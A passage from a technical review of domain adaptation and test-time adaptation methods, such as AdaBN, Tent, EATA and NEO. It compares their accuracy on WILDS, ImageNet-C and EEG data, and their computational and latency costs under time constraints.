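| GlobalWheat: wheat heads in new fields | Average accuracy | 50.5 | – | – | 42.7 | – | 49.3 | – |
| OGB-MolPCBA: activity of new kinds of molecule | Average precision | 28.3 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 19.7 | – | 27.5 | – |
| CivilComments: toxic comments about different groups | Accuracy, worst group | 66.6 | – | – | 66.9 | – | – | 65.7 |
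| Amazon: star ratings by new reviewers | Accuracy, 10th-percentile reviewer | 54.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 52.3 | – | – | 53.9 |

Only five of the 35 combinations beat ordinary training, and the improvement on CivilComments is far smaller than the variation between runs. Noisy Student and SwAV clearly beat ordinary training on the tumour slides and the land-use images. On the tumour slides, they also reduced the standard deviation between runs from 7.4 points to about 2. But Pseudo-Label and DANN each lowered accuracy on the same slides by about 14 points.

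Ordinary training was a strong baseline because, on the first four datasets, it included random distortions of the images. On the tumour slides, these distortions alone raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0% without requiring any target images. They included random colour changes, which imitate the differences in staining between hospitals.

Sagawa and colleagues offer several reasons for the poor results. FixMatch starts using pseudo-labels while the model is still inaccurate, whereas Noisy Student takes them from a fully trained teacher, which may explain why only Noisy Student helped on the tumour slides and land-use images. The successful methods also rely on distortions that leave the label unchanged, which are easy to devise for photographs but much harder for text or molecules. The language models had already trained on text similar to online comments and reviews, so further pre-training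 could add less.

The wildlife images came from cameras other than the target ones, which probably made them a weaker guide to the target. About 13% of them show species absent from the labelled data, so any pseudo-label for those images must be wrong. This breaks Dymond's condition that both domains share the same labels, and an operator who gathers unlabelled images in bulk could easily do the same without noticing.

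Faulty code does not seem to explain these results. On a standard shift from photographs to sketches, the same implementation of FixMatch raised accuracy from 35.9% to 50.2%, and every method except CORAL beat ordinary training. The unlabelled images were also useful. When Sagawa and colleagues trained on the land-use images with their true labels, accuracy in the worst region rose by about 24 points to 58.7%, whereas Noisy Student raised it by only 3 points.

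Later work mostly agrees. *UDA-Bench* (Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker, 2024) compared many adaptation methods under identical training conditions, because the published code for different methods gave different accuracies even with adaptation switched off. In one test, with scenes from the United States as the source and scenes from Asia as the target, a model without adaptation got 34.6% right, while the four adaptation methods tested got between 26.9% and 33.0%.

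Kalluri and colleagues also varied the amount of unlabelled data on two other datasets. In most cases, using a quarter of the target images gave an accuracy within one point of using them all, while using all of the labelled source images instead of half added up to 10 points. They say this plateau conflicts with the theory of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in which more target data should reduce the error. The conflict seems smaller than they suggest, because more unlabelled data shrinks only the allowance for sampling error in the theory's upper bound on the target error. The plateau does count against the first of Dymond's conditions, that the operator has enough unlabelled examples, since current methods seem to have enough fairly soon and the remaining errors have other causes.

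### The cost of a retraining run

A rough estimate of the computation is

$$\text{operations} \approx N \times E \times F \times 3 \times 2$$

where $N$ is the number of target images, $E$ the number of epochs (passes through the collection) and $F$ the number of operations in one forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, which gives the factor of 3. The factor of 2 applies if the engineers process one source image alongside each target image.

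ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, needs about 8 billion operations to process a 224 by 224 pixel image. For 50,000 target images and 20 epochs, the formula gives $4.8 \times 10^{16}$ operations. An NVIDIA A10, a mid-range data-centre GPU, has a peak of about 31 trillion operations per second in 32-bit arithmetic, and training might achieve a third of that. At 10 trillion per second, the run takes 80 minutes.

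Reported times are much longer. Kalluri and colleagues needed about 24 hours per run on an A10, some 18 times the estimate. Most of the runs behind the WILDS results took less than a day on an NVIDIA V100, but SwAV, which did best on the tumour slides, took about three days on four of these GPUs for each dataset. The formula is better read as a minimum, because it leaves out the time for loading and distorting images, and many methods process each image more than once.

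The segmentation method that Englert and colleagues tested takes the equivalent of about 11 forward passes for each pair of source and target images, whereas the simple formula gives 6. Training on the source image takes three. For the target image, the teacher uses one pass to produce pseudo-labels, and training the student takes three for the full image and three for the partly hidden copy. A comparison with the original pretrained network adds about one more.

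Training ran for 40,000 steps with a batch size of 8, using DINOv2-L, a network with about 300 million parameters. If each step handles eight pairs of images of roughly 518 by 518 pixels, a forward pass takes about a trillion operations per image and the whole run takes $3.5 \times 10^{18}$, or about four days at the speed assumed for the A10. Faster GPUs and lower-precision arithmetic would shorten this considerably.

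Engineers rarely get the settings right in one run. Sagawa and colleagues tried ten random settings for most combinations of method and dataset. At 24 hours per run, each combination would occupy one GPU for ten days. Kalluri and colleagues kept the settings from the original publications because they judged that a search would take too much computation. Without target labels, the operator also cannot tell which of the ten models is best. WILDS solves this with labelled data from validation domains, separate from both source and target. A city could use labelled images from an earlier winter this way, but a drone team would need a labelled collection from another disaster, and the settings that work best there may not work best on the new coast.

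Moving the data usually takes less time. If each image takes up 500 kilobytes, 50,000 images come to 25 gigabytes, which take just under three hours to upload at 20 megabits per second. A quarter of the images may be almost as good and would take about 40 minutes. Sending the new ResNet-50 back to a camera takes 40 seconds.

Checking the retrained model can cost more than retraining it, because checking requires labels. Suppose only the adapted model is right on 6% of images, and only the frozen model is right on 4%. The adapted model is then 2 percentage points more accurate, but an operator needs roughly 1,000 randomly chosen labelled images to bring the margin of error down to the size of that gain. An organisation that certifies its software may also have to repeat other tests.

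A city preparing for winter has time for all of this. A drone team that needs a map within hours could at best fit in something like the 80-minute run, with settings chosen in advance and no time to label a proper test set. Dymond's warning about quick adaptation therefore holds for full offline retraining, and tuning and checking seem to be as much of an obstacle as the training itself.

### Better pretraining or a few labels

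The same effort could go into a better starting model. Kalluri and colleagues found that Swin, a newer network about the same size as ResNet-50, reached 55.5% accuracy on a shift from photographs to clip art after training on source data alone. The best published adaptation of a ResNet-50 reached 54.5%. Adaptation also helped the newer network less, with a best relative gain of 7% for Swin compared with 20% for ResNet-50. The pretraining data mattered too. Replacing general photographs with pictures of wildlife raised accuracy on drawings of birds from 50.2% to 58.8%, again without adaptation.

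Some models can do a task without being trained for it. CLIP, which learned from images and their captions, can classify a picture by comparing it with the names of the classes. *Unified modality separation* (2025) reports that unadapted CLIP averaged 71.8% accuracy over twelve transfers between artwork, clip art, product pictures and photographs. Methods that also used labels for 5% of the target images averaged between 72.8% and 82.4%. CLIP did worst on clip art, at 51.7%, and all of those methods beat it there by at least 8 points. A broadly pretrained model can therefore still perform poorly in the domain an operator cares about.

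For street scenes, Englert and colleagues compared adaptation with more varied source data and with a small labelled sample of 186 images, a sixteenth of the labelled training set. Every model in the table started from DINOv2-L, and the scores are mIoU on Cityscapes.

| Labelled source data | No adaptation | Adaptation | Labelled sample, no adaptation | Labelled sample and adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
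| One synthetic collection | 71.8 | 79.8 | – | – |
| Three synthetic collections | 79.7 | 81.5 | 83.0 | 85.1 |
| One real collection | 77.7 | 80.3 | – | – |
| Three real collections | 83.0 | 82.7 | 83.5 | 84.7 |

Adaptation adds 8 points with one synthetic collection but subtracts 0.3 with three real ones. The labelled sample improves results more than adaptation in both rows that allow the comparison, and combining the two matches the performance of a model trained on all the Cityscapes labels. Englert and colleagues doubt that gains of a few points justify the extra complexity in mainstream autonomous driving, where varied labelled data exist. They still recommend adaptation as a fallback when the domains differ greatly and the target data have no labels.

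If a person needs an hour and a half to label every pixel of a street scene, 186 scenes take about 280 hours, although whole-image labels such as "damaged" are much quicker. Training on a small labelled sample can also make the model worse on other kinds of scenes. When a model trained on three collections of real images was then trained on the 186 labelled scenes, its score on WildDash2, a set of varied and difficult scenes from elsewhere, fell from 73.9 to 71.7. Combining the labels with adaptation kept the score at 73.8.

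A large pretrained model reduces the computation needed for retraining but increases the computation needed for every later prediction. At 24 frames per second, DINOv2-L would need about 24 trillion operations per second on images of the size assumed above, compared with 0.2 trillion for ResNet-50 on its smaller images. A server might manage that, but the computer on a small drone probably would not. Adaptation methods also need revision for such models. Englert and Dubbelman (2025) report in *VFM-UDA++* that a common loss, which keeps features close to those of the original network, harmed large pretrained models until the researchers modified the loss.

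The best argument for offline adaptation in these results may be that it protects against a poor choice of source data. When Englert and colleagues replaced one of the three synthetic collections with another, the score fell from 79.7 to 75.9 without adaptation, but only from 81.5 to 80.8 with it. An operator with no target labels cannot tell in advance which mixture of source data will be weaker.

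## Adapting the model while it is in use

A drone team that has no time for offline retraining can use test-time adaptation (TTA), which starts adapting the model with the team's first images of the coast. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) sorts TTA methods by whether they change the input image, the network's internal features, its parameters or its output. The amount of computation they need varies greatly, from one forward pass per image, the same as a frozen model, to dozens.

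### Recomputing the normalisation statistics

Many image networks, including ResNet-50, contain batch-normalisation layers, which keep each feature on a standard scale. For a feature with the value $x$, the layer computes

$$\hat x = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad y = \gamma \hat x + \beta$$

During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation over the current batch, and the network learns the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$. A frozen model uses fixed values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the training images.

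Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on clear images, and fog changes these to 2 and 0.5. The frozen model leaves a value of 2.5 unchanged, so later layers treat it as a very strong response, although in fog it is only one standard deviation above the mean. Adaptive batch normalisation (AdaBN) recomputes the statistics on the foggy images and turns the value into $(2.5 - 2)/0.5 = 1$, which is what a comparable clear image would have produced.

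Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation*, introduced AdaBN, based on the hypothesis that a network's weights hold its knowledge of the labels while the normalisation statistics hold its knowledge of the domain. In support, they showed that a simple classifier given only one layer's means and variances could tell almost perfectly which of two photograph collections a batch came from. AdaBN raised average accuracy only slightly, from 75.5% to 76.7%, over six transfers between product pictures, webcam images and camera photographs.

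AdaBN needs no backward pass, but it does need enough images to estimate a mean and a standard deviation. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) proposes mixing in the training statistics:

$$\mu = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_S + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_T$$

Here $n$ is the number of images in the batch, and $N$ is the number of images the training statistics count for. The variance follows the same rule. With $N = 16$ and a batch of 64, the foggy images get 80% of the weight, and the mean in the example becomes 1.6. A batch of one foggy image would get only 6%.

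Recomputing the statistics is a mild form of domain alignment, so it can go wrong when class proportions change. Suppose a feature equals 1 for damaged buildings and 0 for undamaged ones, and 10% of source buildings are damaged. The feature's mean is 0.1 and its standard deviation is 0.3, so normalisation gives damaged buildings a value of 3 and undamaged ones about −0.3. A later layer might put its boundary halfway between, at about 1.3. After a disaster that damages half the buildings, the recomputed mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and a damaged building gets a value of 1, which is below the boundary. The adapted model misses every damaged building, while the frozen model would have found them all.

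LAME, another method without a backward pass, leaves the network unchanged and adjusts its predictions for a batch. The adjustment is made so that images with similar features receive similar labels, while the predictions stay close to the originals. This can fix an isolated mistake, but if fog has distorted the features of every image in the batch, the predictions for the images with similar features are probably wrong too.

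### Training on the model's own confidence

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) adds a backward pass. For each batch, Tent recomputes the normalisation statistics, makes its predictions and calculates their average entropy, which is low when predictions are confident. It then adjusts every $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in the network to reduce that entropy. These make up less than 1% of the parameters, and the rest stay fixed. The predictions come before the adjustment, so each adjustment affects only later batches.

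Suppose a network gives three classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The entropy is 1.03 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If an update changes the probabilities to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy falls to 0.80 nats. The calculation doesn't use the correct label, so the change counts as an improvement under Tent whether or not the favoured class is right.

Tent can still help because confidence is some indication of whether a prediction is right. Wang and colleagues found that on corrupted images, predictions with lower entropy were more often right. All the images in a batch share the same $\gamma$ and $\beta$, so Tent cannot sharpen each prediction separately. If the confident predictions are mostly right, adjustments that suit them may also move uncertain predictions towards the right class.

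Tent did not always help in the original experiments. When a digit classifier trained on photographs of house numbers was adapted to handwritten digits, Tent cut the error from 18.2% to 10.0% in one pass through the data. In the opposite direction, it raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%, while a UDA method that retrained on both domains reduced it to 38.7%. A high initial error does not fully explain the failure, since Tent helps on some corrupted photographs where the frozen model is wrong even more often.

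Later methods mostly try to make these updates safer. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) reports EATA's finding that adapting on high-entropy images can hurt performance. EATA therefore learns only from images with entropy below a threshold, usually 40% of the maximum. It also skips images whose predictions closely resemble those it has already learned from. With three classes, the threshold is 0.44 nats, so EATA would skip the prediction of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. However, if a model labels a flooded village "unaffected" with probabilities of 0.94, 0.04 and 0.02, the entropy is only 0.27, so EATA would accept the image and train on the error.

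EATA also adds a penalty against forgetting:

$$L_{\text{EATA}} = \text{weighted entropy of accepted images} + c \sum_i \omega_i \left(\theta_i - \theta_i^{0}\right)^2$$

Each $\theta_i$ is a parameter that the method may adjust, and $\theta_i^0$ is its original value. The weight $\omega_i$ is large if the parameter strongly affects predictions on familiar images. Engineers compute it before deployment from a sample of such images. The constant $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty lets the method freely change parameters that barely affect the network's predictions on familiar images.

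SAR combines a filter with sharpness-aware updates. It looks for parameters at which entropy stays low even if they change slightly:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert \le \rho} H(\theta + \epsilon)$$

SAR runs a forward and a backward pass, moves the parameters a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises entropy fastest, and runs both passes again. It then returns to the original parameters and updates them using the gradient from the second backward pass. This reduces the influence of updates that work only at one exact setting of the parameters, which should limit the damage from a misleading batch. SAR needs roughly twice as much computation as Tent.

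### Using several versions of an image

CoTTA trains a student to match a slowly updated teacher, as the offline segmentation methods do. When the original model's confidence is low, the teacher averages its predictions over many distorted copies of the images. CoTTA also resets a small random share of the parameters to their original values at each step to keep errors from building up indefinitely. In *NEO*, Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues (2025) count 35 forward passes for CoTTA.

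MEMO adapts a network to one image at a time. It makes distorted copies of the image, averages the network's predictions for them and updates the network to reduce the entropy of the average. If the network assigns two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for one copy, and 0.1 and 0.9 for another, each prediction is confident but the average is 0.5 and 0.5, which has the highest possible entropy. The update therefore encourages predictions that agree across the copies as well as confident ones, though they can still agree on the wrong class. MEMO then uses the updated network to classify the original image and restores the starting parameters.

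DDA repairs the input and leaves the classifier fixed. It uses a diffusion model, a network trained to produce clean images by removing noise step by step. DDA adds noise to the corrupted image, then uses the diffusion model to remove it while keeping the image's broad structure. If the repair succeeds, the classifier receives something close to a source image. Each denoising step requires another pass through a large network, so DDA requires the most computation of the methods here.

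### Accuracy without time limits

*Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (Alfarra, Itani and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods using a ResNet-50. The test images came from ImageNet-C, a set of ordinary photographs digitally altered with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow and fog. The study used the most severe of five levels and restored the original model before each new kind of corruption. The figures below assume that images wait until adaptation has finished, which favours slow methods.

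| Method | What it changes | Passes through the network | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Nothing | One forward | 82.0% |
| AdaBN | Normalisation statistics | One forward | 68.5% |
| AdaBN mixed with training statistics | Normalisation statistics | One forward | 66.7% |
| LAME | Output | One forward | 82.7% |
| EATA | Statistics, scales and shifts | One forward, and a backward pass for accepted images | 52.0% |
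| Tent | Statistics, scales and shifts | One forward, one backward | 57.3% |
| SAR | Statistics, scales and shifts | Up to two forward, two backward | 56.2% |
| CoTTA | All parameters | Up to 35 forward, one backward | 61.5% |
| MEMO | All parameters, separately for each image | Dozens of forward and backward passes per image | 76.3% |
| DDA | Input image | Many through a diffusion model, then the classifier | 64.4% |

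AdaBN reduces the error by 13.5 points without any additional passes, and Tent reduces it by another 11.2 with one backward pass. EATA reduces it further while learning from fewer images. Beyond that, more computation doesn't improve accuracy on average. Snow and fog, the corruptions most relevant to the city's cameras, follow the same pattern. The error on snow falls from 83.1% for the frozen model to 65.8% with AdaBN, 52.8% with Tent and 48.2% with EATA. These gains are large, but across all the corruptions, EATA still misclassifies more than half of the images.

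Results on some kinds of images also reverse the pattern in the averages. DDA had the lowest error on the three kinds of noise, with 58.6% on Gaussian noise compared with 65.5% for EATA. But on out-of-focus images, DDA raised the error from 82.1% to 87.0%, and AdaBN raised it to 85.0%.

Settings matter nearly as much as the choice between similar methods. When Alfarra and colleagues varied Tent's learning rate (the size of its updates), its average error on four corruptions ranged from 52.2% to 56.4%. An operator without target labels cannot run that search on the target. Newer methods also outperform some of those in the table. Sreeram and colleagues compared nine methods on ImageNet-C, and CMF, published in 2024, performed best most often when there was no time limit.

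### Avoiding the backward pass

Tent and its successors need a backward pass, which some small devices and compressed models do not support. A backward pass is also impossible when a supplier offers a model only as a service and keeps its parameters private. *FOZO* (2026) gives these limits as the reason for the growing number of methods that use only forward passes. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) divides these methods into those that calculate a correction directly and those that search for one by trial and error.

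NEO, the method of Murphy and colleagues, calculates its correction directly. It keeps a running average of the features that reach the final classifier and subtracts this average from each image's features:

$$z_{\text{adapted}} = z - \tilde\mu$$

The justification comes from a theory of how networks behave late in training. If the classes are balanced, the features of clean images should average to zero. Any non-zero average on the new images is therefore the displacement caused by the shift, and NEO can remove it without source data. NEO resembles AdaBN applied to a single layer, using only the mean. It also works on vision transformers, which usually normalise within each image and so have no batch-normalisation layers.

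With 512 images per corruption, NEO raised the accuracy of ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer, from 55.6% to 59.2% on ImageNet-C. Tent reached 56.3% on the same images. Nearly half of NEO's average gain came from one corruption, low contrast, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 58.2%. On the three kinds of noise, the gain was less than a point. NEO can correct only a displacement that all images share. A batch dominated by one class should also distort the average, although Murphy and colleagues found that adapting on images from a single class raised accuracy on the other 999 by more than 3 points.

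ELaTTA searches for a separate correction for each image. Before deployment, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Latent Subspace Coefficients Search*, computed the features of 50,000 source images and found the 16 directions in which they vary most. When a new image arrives, the network computes its features $z$ once, and ELaTTA then tries corrections of the form

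$$z_{\text{adapted}} = z + V p$$

where the columns of $V$ are the 16 directions and $p$ holds 16 numbers. It draws 12 random candidates for $p$, passes each corrected set of features through the final classifier and ranks them by entropy. The next 12 candidates come from a distribution that has moved towards the best ones. After eight rounds, ELaTTA keeps the candidate with the lowest entropy out of all 96. Only the small final classifier runs 96 times, so the total number of operations is close to that of one forward pass.

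The restriction to 16 directions limits what the search can repair. If $\xi$ is the change that the shift has made to the features, Luo and colleagues show that

$$\lVert z_{\text{adapted}} - z_{\text{clean}} \rVert^2 = \lVert \xi_{\parallel} + Vp \rVert^2 + \lVert \xi_{\perp} \rVert^2$$

The search can reduce only the part of the change that lies within the 16 directions, $\xi_\parallel$, and not the part outside them, $\xi_\perp$. ViT-Base features have 768 dimensions, so if the change were spread evenly across them, the search could remove at most about 2% of its squared size. ELaTTA also selects by entropy alone, so, like Tent, it can produce a confident but wrong prediction.

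When images arrived one at a time and the method restarted for each image, ELaTTA did best of the methods that Luo and colleagues compared, raising ViT-Base's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 55.0% to 57.8%. With batches of 64, it reached 59.5%, but three other methods without a backward pass did better. T3A, which rebuilds the final classifier from the features of the new images, reached 60.5%. FOA, which searches for extra inputs to add to the transformer, reached 61.6%. CAZO, which adjusts small layers inside the network, reached 63.2%. FOA and CAZO can change how the network processes the image, but for a single image they need about as many operations as 28 and 41 forward passes, respectively.

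CAZO belongs to a group of methods that estimate the effect of a parameter change by trying it. They move the parameters slightly in a random direction $u$, then in the opposite direction, and compare the losses:

$$\hat g = \frac{L(\theta + \epsilon u) - L(\theta - \epsilon u)}{2\epsilon}\, u$$

Two forward passes therefore replace the backward pass, but they measure the slope in only one direction. A network with millions of adjustable parameters would need many such measurements, so researchers try to adjust fewer. *ZOTTA* (2026) selects a few layers to adjust and reports good results on transformers and older convolutional networks such as ResNet. *Subspace Optimization for Backpropagation-Free Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) searches over a short list of numbers that controls all the normalisation parameters. Its method stops adapting after a while and resumes if it detects a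 new shift.

### Natural shifts and other kinds of model

ImageNet-C is a convenient test, but its corruptions are synthetic. A program applies the same kind of damage to every photograph in a set, the correct labels don't change, and the classes are balanced. These conditions suit methods that estimate one correction from a batch.

Gains are smaller when the images differ in less uniform ways. ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys and other renditions of familiar objects. On this set, Alfarra and colleagues found that AdaBN reduced ResNet-50's error from 63.8% to 60.6%, Tent to 58.1% and EATA to 55.7%. EATA reduced the error by 8 points, compared with 30 on ImageNet-C. SHOT, the source-free method, raised the error to 70.3%, although it had helped on ImageNet-C.

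For transformers, much depends on how accurate the frozen model already is. Alfarra and colleagues used one whose average error on ImageNet-C was 70.1% without adaptation. Tent reduced this to 55.0% and SAR to 43.8%. But on one kind of noise, Tent raised the error from 93.3% to 95.9%, whereas SAR lowered it to 56.9%. The ViT-Base that Luo and colleagues used had an error of 45.0% without adaptation, so better pretraining achieved about as much as SAR did for the weaker model.

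Such models seem harder to improve with little data. On ImageNet-R, none of the eight methods that Murphy and colleagues tested with 512 images raised ViT-Base's accuracy by more than 1.1 points, which is within the margin of error. Luo and colleagues report larger gains for ELaTTA, from 59.5% to 65.3% on ImageNet-R and from 75.5% to 78.2% on ImageNet-V2, which consists of newly collected photographs. These gains are surprisingly large for a correction that uses a single image and the model's own confidence, so it would be useful to confirm them independently. In the same single-image tests on ImageNet-C, MEMO more than doubled accuracy on low-contrast images but cut it on snow from 62.4% to 42.6%. An operator who chooses a method for its average performance could therefore still reduce a camera's accuracy in snow.

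The least encouraging recent evidence comes from medicine. In *Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Foundation Models*, Lee, Pradeepkumar and Sun (2026) tested adaptation on electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity. They used four pretrained models and five datasets, with tasks such as detecting seizures and identifying sleep stages. The models were always tested on patients who were not in the training data, and in some datasets the equipment or electrode positions also differed from those in training.

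Tent and SHOT usually made the models worse. T3A was the only method with a positive average gain in balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) under all three degrees of shift in the study. Its largest gain was 18.9 points, for one model on seizure detection. T3A needs no backward pass. For each class, it averages the features of the stretches of EEG that the model confidently assigns to that class, and uses the result as a new reference point. It then assigns each new input to the class whose reference point matches it best.

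The hardest test moved models trained mainly on scalp recordings to electrodes worn in the ear. For one model, CBraMod, Tent lowered balanced accuracy by 6.4 points and T3A raised it by 4.8. For another, REVE-Large, T3A raised balanced accuracy by 2.2 points but slightly lowered the two other performance measures, so part of its benefit may come from favouring rare classes at the expense of common ones. On one hospital dataset, all three methods made performance worse. Lee and colleagues did not test methods designed for EEG, and they caution that they haven't shown why T3A is more stable.

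Mohapatra, Sui and colleagues (2026) had different results with data from wearable devices. In *Source-Learned Reliance for Selective Test-Time Adaptation of Multimodal Time Series*, they compared eight existing methods, and EATA did best. Their shifts were simulated sensor faults, whereas the EEG study used real differences between patients and equipment. The models and tasks also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the pattern in the image results. Tests on artificial corruptions probably overstate what adaptation will achieve in use.

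### Whether the target must be known in advance

Dymond expects domain adaptation to work only on "known unknowns", which an operator can anticipate and prepare for. This limit applies to offline retraining, which needs target images before the model goes into use, but not to TTA in general. A year before Dymond's survey, Wang and colleagues designed Tent for a setting where only a trained model and the unlabelled inputs it is receiving are available. AdaBN, LAME, T3A, MEMO and NEO can also start without anyone having specified the target domain in advance.

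Other methods need preparation that uses source data instead of target data. EATA needs its parameter weights, ELaTTA needs its 16 directions, and DDA needs a diffusion model trained on source images. Mohapatra and colleagues train their model with some sensors randomly missing, so it can later ignore a faulty one. An engineer can do all of this without knowing which coast the drone will visit or which sensor will fail.

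These methods rely on assumptions about the target rather than knowledge of it. All of them assume the classes remain the same. Those that minimise entropy also assume the model's confident predictions are right often enough to learn from. AdaBN assumes the shift mainly changes the mean and spread of each feature, and NEO assumes it moves the features of all images in a similar way. Two targets with identical unlabelled data lead to identical updates even if their correct labels differ, so the impossibility results for domain adaptation apply here too.

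Some knowledge of the target also enters through the choice of settings. Researchers usually choose Tent's learning rate or EATA's threshold using benchmarks with labels. A setting that works for simulated fog may adapt the model too little or too much for a real flood. The basic form of NEO avoids this problem because it has no settings to tune, but its version for changing conditions has one that determines how quickly the influence of old images fades.

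Methods that use batches also assume that the images in a batch are representative of the new conditions, which can easily be false for a camera stream. At 24 frames per second, a batch of 64 consecutive frames covers less than three seconds of one street. If a bus fills the view, the recomputed statistics will reflect the bus as much as the weather. A city can make its batches more varied by mixing images from many cameras or taking one frame per minute. A single drone over a row of collapsed buildings has fewer options, so a method that adapts to each image separately may suit it better.

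## Measuring what adaptation costs in time

Researchers usually compare test-time adaptation (TTA) methods on stored images. The test program waits for the method to finish adapting to one batch before supplying the next, so a method can take a minute per batch without affecting its score. In deployment, a street camera keeps recording while the model adapts, so the same method could miss most of the images.

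DDA, which repairs images with a diffusion model, is an extreme case. It beats AdaBN on stored images from ImageNet-C but takes about 810 times as long as ordinary prediction. Each corruption in the benchmark has 781 full batches of 64 images, so if batches arrived as fast as the frozen model could process them, the last would arrive before DDA had finished the first.

### Adapting to every k-th batch

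Alfarra and colleagues designed a test in which the data arrive at a constant speed. For each method, they calculate

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{\text{time the method needs for a batch}}{\text{time between batches}} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. A method with $k = 3$ adapts to the first batch, the fourth, the seventh and so on. A second copy of the model, with the most recently adapted parameters, predicts the batches in between. In the main tests, batches arrive exactly as fast as the frozen model can process them. The test recalculates $k$ after every adaptation, because some methods do less work on some batches.

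The table shows the average value of $k$ for each method and its error on ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50.

| Method | Average $k$ | Error if the data wait | Error at constant speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 1 | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| AdaBN | 1 | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| Tent | 3 | 57.3% | 61.6% |
| SHOT | 3 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| EATA | 3 | 52.0% | 55.6% |
| SAR | 8 | 56.2% | 63.4% |
| MEMO | 54 | 76.3% | 81.9% |
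| CoTTA | 103 | 61.5% | 68.0% |
| DDA | 810 | 64.4% | 82.0% |

AdaBN loses nothing, because it adapts during the forward pass. Tent adapts to a third of the batches and loses 4.3 points, but it still beats AdaBN. SAR is slightly better than Tent if each new batch is held until adaptation finishes, but slightly worse if batches keep arriving. CoTTA adapts to only about 8 of the 781 batches, and its error is close to AdaBN's, probably because most of the remaining benefit comes from recomputing the normalisation statistics.

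SHOT improves slightly when it skips batches, and Alfarra and colleagues suggest that it may do better without training on every batch. Another of their tests supports the idea that a method can learn too much. They ran the corruptions one after another, in 11 different orders, without restoring the original model in between. Tent's average error was 84.6% when it adapted to every batch but 65.6% at constant speed. Adapting to every batch seems to have fitted the model too closely to the early corruptions.

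The ranking also depends on how fast the data arrive. SAR had a lower error than Tent only when batches came at an eighth of the full rate or slower, while EATA had the lowest error at every speed tested. With a vision transformer, the time limit raised SAR's error more than Tent's (10.7 points compared with 6.1), but SAR's error was still lower (54.5% compared with 61.1%).

### Counting missed batches as lost

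Sreeram and colleagues make a harsher assumption in *Tempora*, their framework for testing TTA under time pressure. In its hard-deadline setting there is only one copy of the model, and a batch that the system cannot process in time gets no prediction. The score is the share of all arriving images that the system classifies correctly:

$$U = \alpha \times \bar a_{\text{served}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the availability, the share of arriving batches that the system processes, and $\bar a_{\text{served}}$ is the accuracy on those batches. To beat a frozen model with accuracy $a_0$, a method needs $\bar a_{\text{served}} > a_0/\alpha$. For example, a method that misses half the batches has to be more than twice as accurate as the frozen model on the rest.

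Sreeram and colleagues timed the methods on an NVIDIA RTX 4080, a desktop GPU, using a ResNet-50 and batches of 64. At full load, a new batch arrives every 39.9 milliseconds. This interval is the frozen model's average processing time plus a small safety margin. ETA is EATA without the penalty against forgetting, and SHOT-IM is SHOT without the pseudo-labels.

| Method | Total time per batch | Availability at full load | Accuracy on served batches | Correct share of all images |
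|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 38.7 ms | 100% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| NEO | 38.8 ms | 100% | 22.1% | 22.1% |
| AdaBN | 41.1 ms | 97.2% | 31.7% | 30.8% |
| Tent | 97.1 ms | 41.2% | 40.3% | 16.6% |
| ETA | 97.7 ms | 41.0% | 45.6% | 18.7% |
| SHOT-IM | 121.0 ms | 33.2% | 40.6% | 13.5% |
| CMF | 160.1 ms | 25.1% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| SAR | 195.2 ms | 20.6% | 37.6% | 7.8% |

ETA is right on 45.6% of the images it serves, but it serves only 41% of the batches, so its overall score is $0.41 \times 45.6\% = 18.7\%$. That is barely above the frozen model's 18.2% and far below AdaBN's 30.8%. To match AdaBN, ETA would need to be right on 75.1% of the images it serves, and SAR would need an impossible 149.5%.

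ETA takes as long as Tent even though it learns from fewer images, because the software still runs the backward pass for the whole batch. The number of images a method learns from can therefore be a poor guide to its speed.

For every method in the table, the prediction is ready within about 41 milliseconds. Tent then takes another 56 milliseconds to learn, which delays the batches that arrive next. A test that timed only the current prediction would therefore show almost no added time for Tent.

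The availability figures follow closely from the timings. If $\gamma$ is the time between batches and $\delta$ is the time a method needs for each, then roughly

$$\alpha \approx \min\left(1, \frac{\gamma}{\delta}\right)$$

For Tent, this gives 39.9/97.1, or 41%. An operator can therefore estimate availability on other hardware by timing a few batches, without any labels.

This relation holds because Sreeram and colleagues let one batch wait in memory while the processor is busy. Without that buffer, AdaBN would miss a batch by about a millisecond, then sit idle until the next one arrived. Its availability would fall from 97.2% to 50.1%, and its score from 30.8% to 15.9%, below the frozen model's. Storing a batch takes only about 37 megabytes, but queueing raises AdaBN's average response time from 41 to 61 milliseconds.

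### Why the studies disagree about Tent

Under the main protocol of Alfarra and colleagues, Tent classifies 38.4% of the images correctly at full speed, more than twice the frozen model's share. Using the same corruptions, network and batch size, Sreeram and colleagues report 16.6%, less than the frozen model's share.

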